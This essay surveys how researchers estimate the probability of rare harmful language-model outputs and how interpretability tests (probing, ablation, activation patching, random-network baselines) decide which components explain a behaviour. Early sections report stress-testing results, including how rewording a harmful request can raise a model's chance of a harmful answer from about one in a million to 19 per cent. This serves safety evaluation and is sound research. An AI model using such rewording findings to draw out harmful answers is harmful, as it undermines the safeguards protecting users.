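Language models can produce harmful answers through unlucky sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. The corresponding figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3 and 17.9 per cent.

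These counts are sensitive to mistakes by the automated judge that classified the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 per cent of requests would have at least one answer flagged as harmful, even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge makes mistakes less often than that on Olmo's answers, but its error rate could differ for the other models.

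A small change to a prompt can also turn an unlikely answer into a fairly likely one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of responding harmfully to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the most harmful of the 25 rewordings, the chance was 19%. An engineer who reran only the original question would conclude that a harmful answer was bad luck and miss how strongly its probability depended on the wording.

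### Why rare outputs are hard to study

If an output has a probability p on each run, the chance of never seeing it in M runs is (1 − p)^M. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, we need

M ≥ ln(20) / −ln(1 − p), which is about 3 / p when p is small

That means about 300 runs for a probability of 0.01, 30,000 for 0.0001 and 3 billion for one in a billion. By the same rule, if none of the safety team's 100 reruns repeats a dangerous answer, that answer's probability on that prompt is unlikely to be above 3 per cent, but it could still be 1 per cent.

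Seeing an output once is not enough to estimate its probability accurately. Reliably estimating a probability of 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026). The output would appear about 100 times in those samples, giving a typical error of about 10 per cent.

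Cooper and colleagues study how often models reproduce passages from their training text. A single pass through the network gives the probability of every token in a passage, so finding the probability of an exact wording requires no sampling. For example, given the preceding text from *The Great Gatsby*, one model has a probability of 0.143 of continuing word for word. Including slightly altered versions is harder, because over a trillion texts differ from a 50-token passage in at most two tokens. The description "a dangerous answer" also fits an enormous number of texts, so computing the probability of one of them isn't enough to show how likely a dangerous answer is.

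Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples with a method called importance sampling. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and then correct for the alteration:

estimated probability = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here x is a sampled answer, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The original model gives the answer probability p(x), and the altered model gives it probability q(x). Suppose we want to estimate how often the invented model writes "Melbourne", and we alter it to write that half the time. Each "Melbourne" then counts as 0.016 / 0.5, or 0.032. Since half the samples count as 0.032 and the rest as zero, the average is the correct figure of 0.016.

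With this method, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 samples. Ordinary sampling would have only a 5 per cent chance of producing a harmful answer in that many runs. Overall, they matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the method requires access to the model's weights, and any mistakes the judge makes affect the estimates.

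### Estimating how often a rare prompt occurs

Importance sampling on a fixed prompt measures the risk of an unlucky draw. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton instead addressed the risk of a rare prompt. They assumed greedy decoding, which rules out unlucky draws, and studied low-probability estimation, the problem of estimating how often a random input would make a model choose a particular token.

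"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests several methods for estimating how likely small models are to output a given rare token, using eight kinds of random input. Two of the methods search for inputs that make the model output the token and then correct for how unusual those inputs are. Another, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into a part that pushes towards the token and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs. A thousand real activations give a million combinations this way, but the method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

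In two of the models, the better search method had average errors of 2.2 and 3.2, compared with 3.8 and 4.9 for QLD and 6.5 and 6.9 for giving every token the same estimate.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, question this ranking. The search methods often find no input that triggers the rarest tokens, so they estimate the probability as zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid this, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a measure that doesn't need the adjustment. If q is the true probability and p is the estimate, the penalty is

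∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α controls how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. When α is 1.5, guessing a tenth of the true probability incurs about the same penalty as guessing ten times the true probability. When α is 2, the low guess incurs nearly five times the penalty of the high one.

They also introduce GA-AMLS, a method that breaks one very unlikely event into a series of more likely steps. It starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and keeps the 40 per cent that come closest to giving the target token the highest score. It then copies these and varies them at random, favouring activations that resemble ordinary ones, and repeats the process until the target token scores highest. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each step. For example, 23 steps at 40 per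 cent give a probability of just under one in a billion.

The benchmark uses models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than the models people normally use. It covers tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which Wu and Hilton had measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. The average penalties were:

| α | Layers | GA-AMLS | QLD | Better search method |
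|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 17 | 67 | 225 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 51 | 54 | 443 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 28 | 47 | 380 |
| 2 | 1 | 670 | 8 | 83,800 |
| 2 | 2 | 20,500 | 2,017 | 285,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 4,547 | 857 | 279,000 |

The search methods now rank last, partly because their zero estimates count in full and partly because Parulekar and Liu fixed a bug that had made QLD less accurate. Which of the other two methods ranks first depends on how heavily underestimates are penalized. QLD tends to overestimate, so it does better when that penalty is larger. A team worried about a catastrophic answer might reasonably prefer QLD, even though its estimates are often less accurate.

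GA-AMLS sometimes gives estimates that are far too low, apparently because its description of ordinary activations misses some extreme ones. In a test of 12 tokens on the hardest kind of input, 8 per cent of its estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. When that description was replaced with a normal distribution, which makes extreme activations rarer, the figure was 92 per cent. GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD.

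The estimates used as true probabilities are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A one-in-a-billion token comes up only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the typical error is 48 per cent. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable cases, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD at α = 1.5, though it still beat QLD when they gave the rarest tokens more weight.

### Forecasting rare behaviour after release

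A developer may also want to know whether something that never happened in testing will happen after release, when a model receives far more prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability that each test prompt produces a given behaviour. They then forecast two quantities that correspond roughly to a rare prompt and an unlucky draw. The worst-query risk is the highest probability for any single prompt. The aggregate risk is the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once when the model answers each of n prompts once:

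aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A million prompts that each have a one-in-a-million chance give an aggregate risk of 63 per cent, although no prompt is dangerous by itself.

To forecast the worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues assume that each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is about 0.0001 among 100 prompts and 0.001 among 1,000. The negative logarithm falls from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. If it keeps falling by a quarter, the highest probability will be about 0.006 among 10,000 prompts and 0.02 among 100,000. In practice, they fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

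Researchers tested the forecasting method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Both sets of prompts came from the same source, however, so the forecasts could fail if users change their behaviour after release, for example by learning from one another which prompts work.

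*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reduces this problem by using a representative sample of real traffic instead of prompts chosen to cause trouble. It reports results for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and its GPT-5.4 forecast was made without knowledge of the outcome. Its estimates beat those based on challenging prompts in six of nine categories of disallowed content. But when a category's misbehaviour rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5 between releases, assuming that the previous rate would continue did at least as well in six of nine cases.

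### Whether an estimate explains anything

If a researcher estimates the probability of a dangerous answer at one in 10,000, Railton would count that estimate as a small part of the explanation of such an answer, while Woodward would say it explains nothing until somebody finds out what the probability depends on. The estimate doesn't show whether the answer was an unlucky draw or the result of a rare prompt unless the researcher specifies whether the prompt was fixed.

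Estimates become more useful when researchers can repeat them after changing something. Suppose that ablating a component reduces the probability of a dangerous answer from one in 10,000 to one in a million. With ordinary sampling, a researcher would need about 3 million runs of the ablated model to be fairly sure of seeing even one such answer. A more efficient method could make the comparison practical, and the researcher would learn something about what the probability depends on. Angell and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their experiment on rewording prompts.

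A method can also estimate a probability well without showing how the model produces the output. Importance sampling corrects for the altered model's higher rate of harmful answers, but the altered model may produce those answers through a different process than the original model. Parulekar and Liu point out that the extreme activations their method finds may not correspond to any possible text. A forecast can indicate that one prompt in 100,000 will probably be dangerous without identifying the prompt or what makes it dangerous.

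### When an improbable output calls for explanation

The exact wording of almost any long answer is improbable, but we don't usually think it needs a special explanation. In *Calling for Explanation*, Baras develops an idea from the philosopher George Schlesinger about which improbable facts do need one. For Baras, a fact calls for explanation if we have reason to believe that it has an explanation even before we find one.

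If a die lands 12345612345612345612 in 20 tosses, we suspect that something other than chance is responsible. Any particular irregular sequence is just as improbable, but doesn't arouse the same suspicion. Baras proposes that a fact calls for explanation when it belongs to a type that was very unlikely to occur. Orderly sequences are such a type, because nearly all possible sequences are irregular. A thrown stone that flew around at random would also call for explanation, even though its path isn't orderly, because stones hardly ever do that.

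The proposal depends on how we choose the types. Every improbable fact belongs to some improbable type, because we can always define a type that contains only that fact. Baras admits that we have no good theory of which types count, but replies that we face the same difficulty whenever we choose a reference class, and we still make useful estimates of probability. A safety team studying a language model can reduce the difficulty by deciding which types of answer to look for before it reads any answers.

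Suppose the team knows that the model gives a dangerous answer to an ordinary prompt with a probability of one in 10,000. One dangerous answer in 10,000 requests is then unsurprising, and the team has no reason to look for a cause beyond random sampling. But if three of five reruns of the same prompt give a dangerous answer, the team has good reason to believe that something about the prompt is responsible, even if it doesn't yet know what, because the probability of that result with an ordinary prompt is about one in 100 billion.

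Baras distinguishes between a fact that calls for explanation and one that we have a practical reason to explain. A dangerous answer that comes up exactly as often as expected may not call for explanation in Baras's sense. But if the team wants to make such answers rarer, it still has a practical reason to find out why the answer's probability is one in 10,000.

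## Which internal components count as relevant

To explain why a dangerous answer has a probability of one in 10,000, a safety team has to decide which parts of the network are relevant. Interpretability researchers have three main tests, and a component can pass one and fail another. In probing, they check whether a component's activation predicts some fact about the prompt or the output. In ablation, they remove the component and see whether the output changes. In activation patching, they restore the component alone and see whether a lost behaviour comes back.

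### How researchers score each test

A common score for a probe, the classifier that researchers train on the activations, is the AUROC:

AUROC = P(the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative case)

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Like Salmon's criterion of statistical relevance, this detects only correlation.

One way to score an ablation is the KL divergence between the output distribution with the component, p, and without it, p′:

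KL(p ‖ p′) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / p′ᵢ)

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this score to groups of features, including some involved in naming China's capital. In the invented model, removing the attention head that adds 2 to Canberra's logit gives a divergence of 0.35.

In a patching experiment, the clean prompt produces the behaviour and the corrupt prompt doesn't, so researchers measure how much of the behaviour a clean activation brings back. The score in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) is

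restoration = (d_patched − d_corrupt) / (d_clean − d_corrupt)

where d is the difference between two answers' logits. Suppose the clean prompt asks for Australia's capital, so that Canberra leads Sydney by 2, and the corrupt prompt only mentions Australia, so that the two are level. Copying the head's activation across restores the whole lead, and the head scores 1.

Ablation tests whether the network needs a component, and patching tests whether the component is enough, given everything else in the network. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for such experiments, also includes the reverse patch, which copies an activation from the corrupt run into the clean one and so also tests whether the network needs the component.

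### Information that can be read but is not used

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that later layers may never use a property that a probe can read. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this on a probe that detects true statements from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers broke the activations down into features and removed groups of equal size. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27 per cent of the model's outputs. Removing features that mattered only to the probe mostly affected the probe's reading and changed 6 per cent of outputs. Removing random features changed 1 per cent.

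Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap in a medical experiment, though it is harder to interpret. In *Interpretability without actionability*, they gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct 400 patient cases, including 144 that physicians had judged hazardous. The model's replies flagged only 65 of the 144, but a probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards and set the top 20 to the level typical of the hazards the model had flagged. This changed none of the model's verdicts, even when they doubled the level.

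The model may still use what it has encoded about hazards. Basu and colleagues changed only 20 of the features and judged the replies by keywords, which would miss a shift too small to change the wording. When they strongly pushed a later layer's activations in the direction that distinguished caught hazards from missed ones, the model caught 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed before and missed 4 of the 65 it had caught.

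The comparison between 98 and 45 per cent also mixes two kinds of measure. The probe's score depends on how well it ranks the cases, while the model's depends on its threshold for separating hazardous cases from harmless ones. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that always answered "yes" when asked whether a conclusion followed from some premises, so it was right exactly half the time. Yet the gap between its logits for "yes" and "no" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with a score of 0.887, so the output distribution contained information that the top answer didn't show.

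A probe can find an answer that the network never computed. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes recovered the correct result of a calculation that the model got wrong. The numbers in the question were also almost perfectly readable from early layers, so the probes may have learned to do the arithmetic themselves.

Researchers usually test whether a model uses what a probe reads by ablating the direction the probe found, but *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this test can fail. Suppose a network stores the same fact in two places and the probe reads only one of them. Deleting that copy makes the probe fail, but a new probe and the rest of the network can still read the other copy. In Jiang's experiments, on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, a retrained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case Jiang checked.

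Jiang then deleted one direction after another until no probe of this simple kind could beat chance. This lowered the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71 and 89 per cent in relative terms, whereas deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by under 3 per cent. In one of the models, deleting a single direction had lowered accuracy on one task by only 0.02 per cent. So an ablation that has little effect doesn't show that the network doesn't use a piece of information, unless the ablation removed that information.

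### Components that cover for each other

Any test that removes one thing at a time can miss redundant causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and the rocks hit it together. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by this test, neither throw broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have hit a moment later, they call it preemption.

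Language models contain clear cases of preemption. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads contribute strongly to the prediction "Mary". With these heads intact, the logit for "Mary" is 2.57 higher than the logit for "John". Ablating all three changes this difference by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

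Suppose the invented model also had a backup head, which added 2 to Canberra's logit only when the main head was missing. Removing either head alone would leave Canberra's probability at 0.867, and removing both would lower it to 0.468. Patching would identify the main head, since copying its output from the clean prompt to the corrupt prompt restores Canberra's whole lead. It would miss the backup head, which adds nothing on the clean prompt and so has no contribution to copy.

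Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on one component at a time in the intact network can always distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their own score compares two ablations:

growth = effect of removing the component once the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact network

If we measure the effects by KL divergence, the invented backup scores 0.35 − 0 = 0.35, and an idle component scores 0. Gong and colleagues use a related measure based on changes in the logits. In GPT-2 small, their score ranked the known backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ordinary ablation. When they removed other sets of three heads that did about as much damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the main heads in particular. The method requires a researcher to know already which heads are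 the main ones.

The main heads can help explain why the model favoured "Mary" even if it would have favoured "Mary" without them. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adapts Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causation, which allows us to hold some other factor at its actual value while we remove the candidate cause. In the example of Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle, Billy's rock never actually hit it. If we hold that fixed, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as the cause. Similarly, when Gong and colleagues removed the main heads while freezing the backups at their ordinary outputs, Mary's lead fell sharply, so the main heads count as causes. A dormant backup, like Billy's rock, doesn't explain the outcome of an ordinary run, but it helps explain why the model's preference survives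 damage to the main heads.

Other experiments suggest that compensation is common but uneven. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports ablating the five heads in each model that were most involved in continuing repeated text. GPT-2 large lost only 3.6 per cent of this ability, while the worst-affected model lost 63.7 per cent. Compensation can also come from heads that don't duplicate the removed ones. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten Pythia-410M heads that retrieve earlier text, one at a time. Backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped doing so.

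True overdetermination, in which several components are active at once and each is sufficient, is harder to find. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet documented it in a large language model, and that components with the same effect usually add to each other, which makes each one detectable. A search for it would have to test sets of components, and the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Mueller suggests a method that needs less computation, which is to ablate components where they are active, inject high activations where they are not, and accept any component that passes either test.

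### Components that change only the spread

Some neurons make a model more or less confident while hardly affecting which token it ranks first. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explain how these "entropy neurons" work:

1. A language model adds up the outputs of its components. Before turning the total into logits, it divides the total by a measure of its size, a step called LayerNorm.
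2. An entropy neuron adds a large amount to the total, but in directions that have almost no effect on any logit.
3. The total is now larger, so the model divides everything by a larger number. All the logits move closer together, as they do at a higher temperature.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues ablated neurons in GPT-2 small while keeping the divisor fixed. For 100 random neurons, fixing the divisor did not significantly change the ablation's effect. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They also found entropy neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

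Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the explanation by retraining GPT-2 medium to work with a constant divisor. Ablating the three main entropy neurons raised the original model's prediction error but had no effect on the altered model. The altered model was also more confident, with the average entropy of its output distribution falling from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues think the loss of the entropy neurons only partly explains this drop. *INTRYGUE* (2026) reported that ablating 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered entropy when models answered questions, while ablating random neurons changed almost nothing.

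Whether such a neuron is relevant depends on what is being explained. Suppose the invented model has a neuron that halves every logit. Without it, the logits would be 8, 4 and 0, and Sydney's probability would be 0.018 instead of 0.117. Under greedy decoding, the neuron doesn't help explain the output, because the model answers "Canberra" either way. Under sampling, it makes "Sydney" over six times as likely, so it belongs in an explanation of why the model gets the capital wrong so often, even though it has nothing to do with Australia or capitals.

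A component that affects a model's confidence may still fail to explain why two models differ in confidence. Developers usually train a model further after it has learned to predict text, and this changes how confident it is. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, which help regulate confidence, before and after that training. Their properties were also very similar, so they can't account for the change.

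### How the outcome measure changes the verdict

The table shows what four common measures register when a researcher removes different components from the invented model. Each row is a separate experiment.

| Component removed | Top answer | Canberra's logit minus Sydney's | Probability of "Canberra" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Canberra | 2 | 0.867 | 0 |
| Head that adds 2 to Canberra's logit | Canberra and Sydney tie | 0 | 0.468 | 0.35 |
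| Neuron that halves every logit | Canberra | 4 | 0.982 | 0.17 |
| Neuron that lowers Melbourne's logit by 2 | Canberra | 2 | 0.787 | 0.06 |
| Neuron that adds 2 to every logit | Canberra | 2 | 0.867 | 0 |

Only the head affects the top answer. The neuron that suppresses Melbourne doesn't affect Canberra's lead over Sydney, but it does affect the probabilities. The last neuron rightly fails all four tests, though it would pass a test that measured only Canberra's logit.

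*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) points out the opposite problem, that a component may support the right answer only by lowering the logits of wrong ones. One remedy, which *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses, is to subtract the average logit of all the alternatives from the answer's logit. Canberra leads by 3 on that measure, and removing the neuron that lowers Melbourne's logit reduces the lead to 2. The same paper also counts how often an intervention changes the top token.

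KL divergence covers the whole distribution but ignores the direction of a change. In a patching experiment, a component could get a high score for moving the output away from the corrupt distribution without moving it towards the clean one. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) therefore subtracts one divergence from another:

score = KL(p_corrupt ‖ p_patched) − KL(p_clean ‖ p_patched)

In that paper's experiments, the corrected score gave much the same results as a logit difference. *Weight Patching* (2026) likewise found that KL divergence and a measure of similarity between internal activations picked out nearly the same components. Both papers studied how models follow an instruction or refuse a request, and the components important for these behaviors may be easy to find by any measure.

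A shortcut in calculating the effect can matter more. Researchers often estimate a component's direct contribution to the logits by treating LayerNorm's divisor as fixed. Baroni and colleagues compared these estimates with the true direct effects of the attention heads in GPT-2 small and found an average error about half the size of the average effect. Because the shortcut ignores changes in the divisor, it also misses most of an entropy neuron's effect.

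### How much to leave out

A researcher who has chosen a test and a measure still has to decide how much detail to include. Mueller gives the example of Pythia-70M, a small model that can continue numbered lists. An earlier study had traced this ability to a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but it showed no earlier features leading into that one. When Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the outcome, he found early features that detect particular numbers, later ones that detect lists of numbers, and still later ones that detect numbers in increasing order. He recommends including at least some of these steps if the aim is to predict how the model will handle new kinds of text. Someone who only wants to edit the model's output may not need them.

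Philosophers disagree about whether leaving out detail makes an explanation better in itself. *Should Explanations Omit the Details?* discusses a conductor who is annoyed because Bob coughed. Anyone's cough would have annoyed the conductor, so it seems better to leave Bob out. But "Socrates drank hemlock" seems to explain his death better than "Socrates drank poison". To resolve this, the paper divides an explanation into the facts of the case and the generalisation that connects them to the outcome. The facts should be as specific as possible ("Bob coughed") and the generalisation should cover as many cases as possible ("if anyone coughs, the conductor is annoyed"), because both choices give us more information.

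For the invented model, we would state the exact prompt and add that the head raises Canberra's logit on any prompt asking for Australia's capital. This is good advice about the generalisation, but it allows too many facts, because recording the activation of an idle feature also adds information, and Salmon was right that such facts spoil an explanation.

Franklin-Hall (2016) raises a more basic problem in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*. The "new mechanists" are philosophers of science who hold that we explain what a system does by describing its organised parts and how they interact. She argues that they have no principled way to choose the parts. A textbook explains how a nerve cell passes on a signal by describing membranes, channels and ions. We could instead cut the cell into four chunks and say that each chunk changes the state of the next. That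 description would be true, causal and about organised parts, but nobody would accept it as a good explanation. A description of every atom would also be true, but far too detailed.

The mechanist Carl Craver proposed a test for real components. Changing the component must be able to change what the system does, and changing the system's input must be able to change what the component does. Franklin-Hall replies that a quarter of a nerve cell passes this test. A quarter of a language model's layers also passes. A component made up of the capital head and 50 idle features would get the same ablation and patching scores as the head alone.

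Some mechanists limit the detail in an explanation by describing a system's parts one level down and treating how those parts work as a separate matter. Franklin-Hall objects that we can't identify the level below until we know which parts are real. She also thinks these mechanists should justify stopping there, since they believe that looking inside the system improved the explanation.

Williams and colleagues give up the search for a single correct way to divide activations into features, since they think there may not be one. The number of features researchers find depends on the settings they choose, and many researchers treat this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features. For Williams and colleagues, a good division is one that helps with a particular aim, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception.

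Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite position, arguing that each model contains one ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which a faithful explanation has to match step by step. That requirement alone would favour a complete list of the network's calculations, but they also want an explanation to compress what it describes into something people can understand. They don't specify exactly how to balance compression against accuracy, so Franklin-Hall's question about the right level remains open.

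Williams and colleagues have the more practical answer, because an aim can rule out many bad divisions. A developer who wants to correct a model's answer about the capital of Australia without damaging anything else can't do much with a component as large as a quarter of the layers. The aim also affects whether to include redundant parts. A researcher can leave out the dormant backups when explaining why GPT-2 small normally writes "Mary", but has to include them to predict what the model will do after somebody removes the main heads. When Gong and colleagues added the backups they had found to the standard account of this behaviour, its measured incompleteness under such interventions fell from 0.47 to 0.24.

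## How closely an explanation must match the model's probabilities

Adding the backup heads made the standard account of GPT-2 small more complete, but it still didn't match the model exactly. Any account simple enough to be useful will differ from the model somewhat, so researchers have to decide how much difference they can accept and how to measure it.

The easiest check is whether the account and the model have the same top answer. Suppose a researcher's account of the invented model predicts probabilities of 0.95 for Canberra, 0.04 for Sydney and 0.01 for Melbourne on the bare prompt about Australia. The true figures are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Canberra comes first in both lists, so the account passes, and it would predict every answer correctly under greedy decoding. Under sampling, it predicts about 400 "Sydney" answers in 10,000 runs, but the model gives about 1,170.

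The KL divergence of the account from the model registers this error:

0.867 ln(0.867 / 0.95) + 0.117 ln(0.117 / 0.04) + 0.016 ln(0.016 / 0.01) ≈ 0.054

Each sampled answer provides, on average, 0.054 nats of evidence against the account (a nat is about 1.44 bits). After about 55 answers, the evidence will typically favour the true probabilities by 20 to 1.

This test rewards correct probabilities, whether they are high or low, so it fits Railton's view better than Hempel's. But it gives little weight to rare outputs. If the model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 runs and the account predicts once in a million, the divergence is only about 0.0004 nats. A safety team should therefore compare the two probabilities of that answer directly. (If the account says that an answer is impossible and the model sometimes gives it, the divergence is infinite.)

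Measuring the divergence on one prompt takes little compute even for a large model, because a single run of the network gives every next-token probability. Most accounts are meant to cover many prompts, though, and averaging over them can hide errors. In the Opera House example, an account that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.166 on every request matches the overall rate. But it is 0.05 too high for the nine users in ten who send the bare prompt and 0.43 too low for the others, and these errors cancel out in the average. Errors can also cancel out when researchers compare a circuit's average logit difference with the whole network's.

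Divergences can't cancel, because they are never negative. The average divergence across prompts is 0.056 nats for this account. That equals 0.081 bits, the value Greeno's measure gives to the mention of the Opera House, which this account ignores. But the average doesn't show how uneven the errors are, since the divergence is 0.009 nats on the bare prompt and 0.48 on the other one.

### Tests against random networks

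A good score means little if the method would have produced a good score for any network. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

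*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. It cites studies in which popular methods gave plausible explanations of networks that had random weights and so had learned nothing. These methods include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter, sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features, and searches for circuits.

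The paper's remedy is to apply the same method to a number of random networks with the same architecture and see how often they do as well as the trained one:

p-value = (1 + random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + random networks tested)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained network's score, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get a p-value below the conventional threshold of 0.05 if none of them matches the score.

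The paper reports three experiments with probes, each using 100 random networks:

- **Sentiment.** Probes tried to tell from BERT's activations whether 1,000 sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. At every layer they did much better than guessing, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on random networks.
- **Parts of speech.** Probes identified nouns, verbs and so on in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks.
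- **Location.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from how Pythia-160M represents their names. They explained about 45 per cent of the variation before the network had processed the names at all, using only its learned starting values for each token. Passing those values through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was clearly significant.

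The test measures how much training added, so it applies Salmon's relevance requirement to training. A layer can fail the test and still contain the information, because the words of a review already carry much information about its sentiment, and much of that survives random layers. In the sentiment experiment, the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger experiment might have found a significant difference there.

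The result also depends on what the researchers randomise. In the location experiment, they kept the learned starting values to find out what the later layers contributed. The test is practical for large models because it requires no retraining, and some versions need at most one extra run of the network. For example, researchers can shuffle the labels or randomly rotate the activations at one layer.

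### When several explanations fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes on to propose that researchers treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. They would state which questions about the network the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. The best explanation e is then the one with the smallest average error:

L(e) = average, over the questions, of the error in e's answer

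A circuit is usually judged by how closely it reproduces the network's output, and the error is the KL divergence between the two output distributions. Researchers would also report the uncertainty in that error, as they would for any other estimate.

More data won't help choose between two explanations that predict equally well on every input. The paper illustrates this with a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if either of them is 1. An explanation that cites only A, only B, or both predicts every output correctly. Choosing the smallest explanation rules out the one that cites both, but it still leaves a tie between A and B, which are interchangeable.

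We can choose between the explanations by considering interventions. If somebody sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that cites only B predicts 0. The explanation that cites only A makes the same mistake when B is set to 1. Only the explanation that cites both parts is always right. This test follows Woodward's idea that an explanation should let us predict what would happen if things were different. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one arbitrarily.

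Backup components make the problem worse because researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it, which can activate a backup. In the version of the invented model with a backup head, that head adds 2 to Canberra's logit only when the main head is missing. A circuit that contains the backup but not the main head gives exactly the right probabilities, because ablating the main head activates the backup. Its KL divergence from the model is zero, even though the backup does nothing in an ordinary run. To find the mistake, researchers would have to compare the circuit's internal activations with the model's, as well as its outputs.

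*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions a real disagreement of this kind. Two teams studied the same model, trained on an algorithmic task, and proposed contradictory mechanisms, although each explanation appeared valid.

### Explanatory virtues

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by preferring, for example, the simpler one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect such criteria from the philosophy of science and call them explanatory virtues, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They give many of them mathematical definitions:

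- **Accuracy** is the probability of the observed data given the explanation.
- **Fruitfulness** is the probability of data that nobody had when they devised the explanation.
- **Co-explanation** is how much more probable the explanation makes the observations together than we would expect from its success with each one separately. An attention head that helps the model name the capitals of both Australia and Canada might provide this.
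- **Simplicity** can mean citing few entities, having a short description, or being the output of a short program.

An explanation is also "hard to vary" if small changes to it would only lower the value of

log(accuracy) − complexity

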